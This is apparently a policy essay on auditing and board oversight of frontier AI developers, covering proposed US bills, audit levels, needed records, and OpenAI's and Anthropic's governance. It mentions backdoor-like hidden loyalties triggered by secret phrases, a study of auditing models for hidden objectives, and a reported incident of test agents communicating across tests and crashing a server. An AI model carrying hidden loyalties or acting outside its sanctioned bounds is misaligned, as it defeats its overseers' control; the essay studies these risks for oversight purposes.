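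U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 (*Congress moves at tech pace*). It grew out of a longer draft under which licensed private firms, called independent verification organizations, would have audited the largest developers twice a year (*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*). Under the July bill, the verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to a center in the Commerce Department. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it (Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*). Trahan has since revised the bill.

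Licensing would give the government some control over who qualifies as a verifier, and the threat of losing a license would give verifiers a reason to be honest. But the same threat did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. It matters more whether the developer can choose among several licensed verifiers and drop one that causes trouble.

The draft SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would also let the government block dangerous models, but most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. The Act's main advantage over the accord is that developers would have no say over who reviewed them. Evaluators who worked in one company every day would lose their distance from its staff, as resident inspectors at nuclear plants do, so the law would need to limit their terms or rotate them among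 developers.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm could come from a single incident. The longer federal draft drops that condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it could cover harm that builds up slowly. But it still defines catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. A chief executive who quietly gained control over a government might cause none of these until it was too late to stop them.

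### Two proposals for deeper audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that works on standards for auditing AI companies. Its director, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use confidential information to examine the whole organization as well as its models, and state how much confidence their work justifies.

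Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor takes much on trust. Higher levels involve more access and more independent checking. At the fourth level, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They suggest that frontier developers start at the first level and that the most advanced aim for the second in the near term.

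That is a sensible order for most risks, because a developer usually wants to know if its model is dangerous. It is less reassuring for an insider power grab, where the people who supply the auditor's information may have something to hide. Olympus's executives got past several audits that would have been adequate for an honest company. Checking a developer's leaders would need something near the fourth level, at least for the few records that show what those leaders can do.

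Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that developers should have a permanent internal audit team, which is standard in other large companies. Internal auditors check whether the company's ways of controlling risk work. They are employees but are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Schuett thinks they could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture than managers would, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

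Internal auditors would be at the company all year and would know which records exist. Someone like Ebeling at Thiokol, who took his worries to people who couldn't act on them, would have had better people to tell. Schuett also notes that internal auditors slow the company down, depend on individuals noticing what is wrong, and can fall under management's influence.

Internal auditors work amid the same normalized practices as their colleagues, so they can't replace outside reviewers. The two could work well together if the internal team kept a complete record of exceptions and an outside firm judged whether they were acceptable. The accord's internal team could keep this record, but to be independent, its head would need protection from dismissal by the chief executive, which the accord doesn't mention.

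### What testing a model can't reveal

Most reviews of frontier developers cover what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it might act against its developer's wishes. A reviewer can answer these questions well and still know almost nothing about the people in charge.

Suppose a reviewer sends 10,000 test requests to a developer's newest model, and the model refuses every dangerous one. The chief executive's team may be using a different copy that refuses fewer requests, and the tests can't reveal this because they never touched that copy. A model's answers also don't show who has permission to switch off its safeguards, which is recorded in the company's access settings. Tests also wouldn't show whether the chief executive can run ten thousand agents at a time while an ordinary employee can run only ten, because each agent would behave the same way.

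Hidden loyalties are different, because a tester could in principle trigger one and see the model act on it. In practice, this is unlikely if the loyalty stays dormant until the model receives a secret phrase. Five words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10²⁰ sequences, and trying them all at a billion tests a day would take more than 200 million years.

Reviewers do much better if they can examine the model's internal workings and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This result is encouraging, but the researchers hadn't tried to falsify the training data. A leader who had secretly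 trained a model to be loyal to them could give auditors a clean dataset and withhold the real one.

The accord doesn't close this gap. The White House describes the auditor's job as monitoring model safety, and the controls cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and models that get into systems they shouldn't. A company could comply fully with the accord even if its auditor never asks who can override a safeguard. The EU code calls for developers to protect their models from insiders, but an executive who uses a model with the company's approval may not count as a security threat.

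### The records an auditor would need

An audit of leaders' conduct would rely mostly on paperwork and computer records.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| A full list of models and variants, including unreleased ones | Whether some people use a version with fewer safeguards |
| Permissions, and every change to them | Who can override a safeguard, and who gave them that power |
| Usage logs, with a list of exempt accounts | Who uses internal models without logging or limits |
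| Computing time on the company's servers | Whether the logs account for all the use that took place |
| Training data and instructions, with approvals | Who could have planted a loyalty, and whether anyone checked |
| Digital fingerprints of tested and working models | Whether the company uses the same model that reviewers tested |
| Earlier versions of the access rules | How far current practice has moved from the original standard |
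| Internal complaints and what happened to them | Whether staff noticed a problem and managers ignored it |

Auditors often check a random sample, but this works badly when only a few people hold the dangerous powers. If 5 accounts out of 5,000 are exempt from logging, an auditor who picks 100 accounts at random has only about a 10 percent chance of finding one of them. It would be better to examine every account with special powers and sample the rest.

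A dishonest company could leave accounts off the list, so the auditor should also compare records that different people keep. Suppose the servers ran internal models for a million hours last month, but the usage logs account for only 940,000. The company would have to explain the other 60,000 hours. The cause may be innocent, such as a broken logging tool, but the auditor could not have found the gap from the logs alone. At Olympus, the payments to the Gyrus adviser were visible in the same way.

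An auditor who has the access rules from three years ago could list every exception the chief executive's team has gained since, and ask the board whether it would have approved them all at once.

### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these records private. Logs can contain customers' data, unreleased research and confidential deals, and a rival or foreign government could bribe or hack any additional reader. At OpenAI, the investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but the company let them publish only 30 word for word and had them paraphrase others.

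Confidentiality is a stronger argument against publishing records than against letting an auditor read them. Financial auditors routinely see secrets that could move a company's share price. Developers can have auditors work on site without taking copies, as METR's investigators did, and bar them from working for competitors for a time afterward.

An audit of access needs less sensitive material than a safety test does. The auditor mainly has to know who used which model, when, and with whose approval, and usually doesn't need to read the conversations. But the auditor can't tell from a log entry whether an executive used the model for ordinary business or to plan a coup. The company and the auditor could agree in advance on when the auditor may read the conversations, for example when someone has used a model with reduced safeguards and no reason was recorded.

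The public could then get a short standard statement of how many accounts are exempt, how many people can override safeguards, and whether the company refused the auditor any records. METR's statement about redactions is a useful precedent. Companies shouldn't be able to edit the public statement.

### Scarce expertise

Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work for the developers. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner credits METR, Apollo Research and Transluce with the strongest independent work, and describes them as small groups that depend on the access they can negotiate. It also argues that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe. Requiring audits before there are enough auditors could produce weak reports that give false reassurance.

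The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. But the team would have to pay enough to compete with those developers for staff, a problem familiar to the New York Fed and the NRC.

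The shortage is also less severe for the kind of audit that would reveal a power grab. Judging whether a model is hiding an objective takes a specialist, but an experienced security auditor can compare a list of permissions with a written rule. Accountants already examine companies' access controls for a standard report called SOC 2. Desai describes a new service that combines these examinations with quarterly technical tests of AI agents, and argues that neither accountants nor model testers can assess a whole AI system alone. A mixed team could assign its few specialists to the training data and leave the access records to the others.

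AI agents can do more of the reading, but METR had to accept much of GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis without verifying it. Having a second model from another developer analyze the same records independently would at least have shown where the two analyses differed.

### Lost knowledge

Rotating reviewers would also burden developers, whose staff would have to explain the same complicated systems to new people every few years. METR's experience helped it review Anthropic's research-risk report, because it could draw on private information from an earlier review that a new reviewer wouldn't have had. At OpenAI, even experienced investigators needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of data.

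Companies also change so fast that some of this knowledge soon goes out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation as of July 15. Mowshowitz thought that delay would have been fine a year earlier, but that July 15 was now quite a while ago. A reviewer who understood a developer's systems in 2024 may have little advantage over a newcomer by 2027, except in remembering what the rules used to be. That memory is the part of the reviewer's knowledge worth keeping, and the easiest part to write down.

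Two reviewers, such as METR and another organization, could examine a developer in alternate years, each leaving the other its notes, unanswered questions and list of exceptions. Limited evidence from medical device plants gives some support for this. As with audit partners, the incoming reviewer could write down its own concerns before reading the notes.

For this to work, someone other than the developer's managers has to choose the next reviewer and make sure that person gets the previous reviewer's notes. Under the accord, the company's leaders could control both.

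## Board observers and outside directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

Auditors hired under the White House accord will report to a committee of the company's board. Unlike an auditor, the board can dismiss a chief executive. But Olympus's board used that power to remove Michael Woodford, who was asking the right questions, so a board's value as a check depends heavily on who its directors are and what they know.

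Outside directors, who don't work for the company, have a vote. Some boards also admit observers, who attend meetings and receive papers but can't vote.

### What an observer can do

An observer's rights usually come from a contract, often one an investor negotiated along with its investment. The contract typically lets the observer listen, read the board's papers and sometimes speak. It also lets the company withhold papers or ask the observer to leave when directors take legal advice, discuss trade secrets or consider something that affects the observer's employer.

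Directors have much stronger rights. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors can inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their job. They also owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, managers had received positive tests for listeria for years, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety and its minutes recorded no discussion of the tests.

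An observer usually has no such duties. The same year, a federal appeals court ruled that two observers at Tibet Pharmaceuticals weren't liable as directors for a misleading share offering. The court reasoned that they couldn't vote, that shareholders couldn't remove them, and that their loyalty was to the firm selling the shares. An observer who notices something wrong can raise it, but usually has no legal duty to do so and can't make the board respond.

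### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

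Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said in an interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that two senior executives had given the board documents about Altman's conduct shortly before the dismissal. The directors therefore had information that hadn't come through the chief executive, and the votes to act on it, but they couldn't uphold their decision against opposition from the staff and the largest investor. The case is weaker evidence about safety than it might seem, because a law firm that reviewed the dismissal found a breakdown of trust and concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

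OpenAI announced on November 29, 2023, that Microsoft would get a nonvoting observer on its board. In early July 2024, Bloomberg reported that Apple, which was adding ChatGPT to its devices, would get a similar seat and had chosen its executive Phil Schiller to fill it. About a week later, Microsoft gave up its seat, writing that the new board had made significant progress and that Microsoft's limited role was no longer necessary. Apple never took up its seat. OpenAI said it would have no observers and would hold regular meetings with partners and investors instead.

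Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain were then examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft didn't mention them in its letter, but their interest is a plausible reason it gave up its observer seat. Having Apple as a second observer would also have been awkward, since Apple and Microsoft compete and OpenAI might often have had to ask one of them to leave a meeting.

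Microsoft's observer could bring a newcomer's perspective by comparing OpenAI's practices with those of a much older company. But the observer worked for Microsoft, which made money when OpenAI's models reached customers. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 before the two companies' joint board for reviewing the safety of new models had reviewed the test. An observer from Microsoft would probably not have objected to a shortcut that helped a product ship sooner.

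A commercial standard could still help against some insider power grabs. If an OpenAI executive had kept the strongest model for private use, Microsoft would have lost access to technology it was paying for and would have had good reason to complain. It would have had less reason to object if the executive had shared the advantage with Microsoft.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

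OpenAI now has an observer who doesn't represent an investor. In October 2025 it reorganized so that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company through a special class of shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the reorganization, and each obtained promises in return for not objecting.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the board of OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

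The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The memorandum gives the chair "full observation rights" at every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and lists none of the usual grounds for asking an observer to leave. Unlike Microsoft's observer, Kolter can act on what he hears, because his committee can stop a release.

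Kolter is entitled to see everything the company's directors regularly receive, and any extra safety information they get. But managers write most of what a board reads. If the chief executive's team stopped logging its use of internal models and left this out of the board's papers, Kolter would receive the same incomplete papers as the directors.

The company must also give the foundation reasonable access to employees, research and models, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to have a security engineer produce a list of every account exempt from logging.

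The foundation may be reluctant to press such a dispute. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that opposed the reorganization, points out that every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. These directors, who include Altman, would be on both sides of the dispute, and if they used the foundation's power to remove the company's directors, they would mostly be removing one another. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide the yearly training they must take on keeping the two roles apart.

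*Not For Private Gain* also found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the committee's members are part-time. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives to its boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

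### A director who knows both companies

Both states required the foundation to have, within a year of the reorganization, a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board. The coalition complained that OpenAI had not yet named one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, may now fill that role. He announced in September 2026 that he was joining the foundation's board and its safety committee, and didn't mention the company's board.

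If he stays off the company's board, he satisfies the version in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which specifies two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's version is harder to interpret because it specifies a "current" foundation director in addition to the chair, and "current" could mean already serving in October 2025.

Christiano is unusually well placed to compare OpenAI's practices with its own past and with a competitor's. He worked at OpenAI until early 2021, before it released ChatGPT. He was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then worked on AI safety for the US government.

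He also recorded his views before he could get used to OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4 percent risk that people would catastrophically lose control of AI over the next year, and a 15 percent risk over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. If he sounds less worried in 2028, people can ask what changed. However, the statement covers only AI systems that escape human control, not leaders who abuse their control over AI.

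### What the committee has done so far

Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives, but without details of the delays it is hard to tell whether they concerned anything that managers wanted to ignore.

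The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of oversight at OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that agents in separate tests were communicating, but didn't understand why it mattered. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required." After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and restarted the tests three days later. One employee said related incidents had "been happening for a while."

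That remark suggests that some staff had come to see such incidents as routine. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of them before the attack. Its remit covers how OpenAI develops and releases models, so it could have asked about such incidents. But it would first have had to learn of a problem that the people closest to the incidents hadn't recognized. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

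The attorneys general also provide an outside check. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission or who controls it, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the change.

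These rules would catch a single dramatic step but not a gradual loosening of the limits on who can use which model, because no single exception would be large enough to require notice. The memorandum may be more useful as a dated record of what OpenAI promised. Neither side can end it alone, and a lawyer who joins the attorney general's office in 2030 can compare it with what the company is doing then.

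### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors, and it has no power to stop a model. Since the company listed its shares in November 2026, the trust elects four of the seven directors and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, so they can normally choose those three.

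The trust can also remove the directors it elects. Its share has no expiry date, but the founders' share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. It is less clear who can remove them. In early October, the blogger loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the trust's governing agreement wasn't public. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), made the same point two weeks later.

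A vacant seat weakened the trust's influence over Anthropic's board more than any rule about terms did. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Two of the shareholders' choices were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The company's charter at the time allowed the chief executive to break a tie. The trust had still not replaced Kreps in early October, so for more than four months it lacked the majority it was entitled to.

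Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August to become chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, the company it oversees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But trustees who can move to well-paid jobs at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even if they own no shares. A waiting period of a year or two before such moves would reduce this problem.

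The four remaining trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, an economist; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may be less of a problem for preventing an insider power grab than for stopping a dangerous model, since Bernanke, as a former central banker, knows a good deal about institutions that limit the power of the people who run them.

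| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The foundation's board | The existing trustees |
| Who can remove them | The foundation's board | Not public as of October 2026 |
| Length of service | No limit in the California memorandum | One year, renewable indefinitely |
| Main power | Halting a release | Electing and removing four of seven directors |
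| Right to information | The company board's papers, and reasonable access to staff and models through the foundation | Advance notice of some major actions |
| Who might override it | The foundation's board | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has few ways to learn about problems without going through management. "loops" gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example of an action requiring advance notice, but that example wouldn't cover a chief executive who quietly used the model inside the company. The directors the trust elects have the legal right to inspect records, but they need some reason to look. The trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk report.

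Outside directors could get more information through a few direct channels, none of which would require new legislation. The head of internal audit could meet them without executives present, staff complaints about executives could go straight to a director, and the board could receive the full list of people exempt from access rules rather than a summary.

### The board committees under the accord

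According to Stan, the companies aim for the accord's independent board committees to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance.

By then the auditors may have been in the job for only a month, so each committee may have little besides plans to review at its first meeting. It could still ask for information that will be hard to reconstruct later, such as a record of who could override each safeguard in January 2027. Without that record, the committee would have to judge changes in 2028 against what managers remembered.

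Anthropic could fill its committee with directors chosen by the trust. OpenAI has a harder choice, because its safety committee belongs to the foundation and Kolter isn't a director of the company. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so outside directors need his support. A committee member who meets any ordinary definition of independence can still lose the seat for opposing him.

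### How long directors should serve

Directors face the same trade-off between knowledge and distance as auditors and resident inspectors. In *Zombie Board* (2018), a study of American companies, Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found that a company's value tended to rise with its directors' average tenure up to a point, and then fall. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and decisions about the chief executive's pay followed a similar curve. They attribute this pattern to directors learning about the company at first, but eventually becoming too close to its managers.

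The pattern alone doesn't prove that tenure affects performance, because a struggling company might replace its directors and a comfortable one might keep them too long. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at cases where an outside director died suddenly. Share prices tended to rise when the death moved the board's average tenure closer to the best level, and to fall when it moved the average further away. This is better evidence, although it measures investors' expectations, not whether the remaining directors noticed more.

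An early version of the research put the peak at about nine years. Under the UK's corporate governance code, more than nine years on a board is a sign that a director may no longer be independent, and companies that disagree should explain why. But the code's threshold applies to one director's total service, while the research concerns average tenure across the whole board. If start dates were evenly spread, a board whose directors each served nine years would have an average tenure of four and a half years, and an average of nine would require each director to serve about eighteen.

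Most outside directors and trustees at these two companies have served for far less time than either figure. Anthropic's four trustees had served for less than a year and a half on average by December 2026, and only Shah had been there since the trust began in 2023. For now, the greater danger is that too few of them remember what their company used to promise.

A board can lose that memory when its directors change, as happened at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on research into controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research had never received close to that share. By then, Altman and Adam D'Angelo were the only directors who had been on the board when OpenAI made the promise. The others could have read about the promise, but they had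 not heard the discussions about what it meant and how the company would keep it.

A long-serving director can say "we told people we would never do this," and colleagues can't dismiss the objection as a newcomer's misunderstanding. The same director may also have approved each exception since, and have reasons to defend them. Boards can get some of the benefits of both long service and newcomers by staggering departures. On a seven-person board with evenly spaced nine-year terms, a new director would arrive roughly every fifteen months, and about three directors would remember how the company worked five years earlier, whereas none would with three-year terms.
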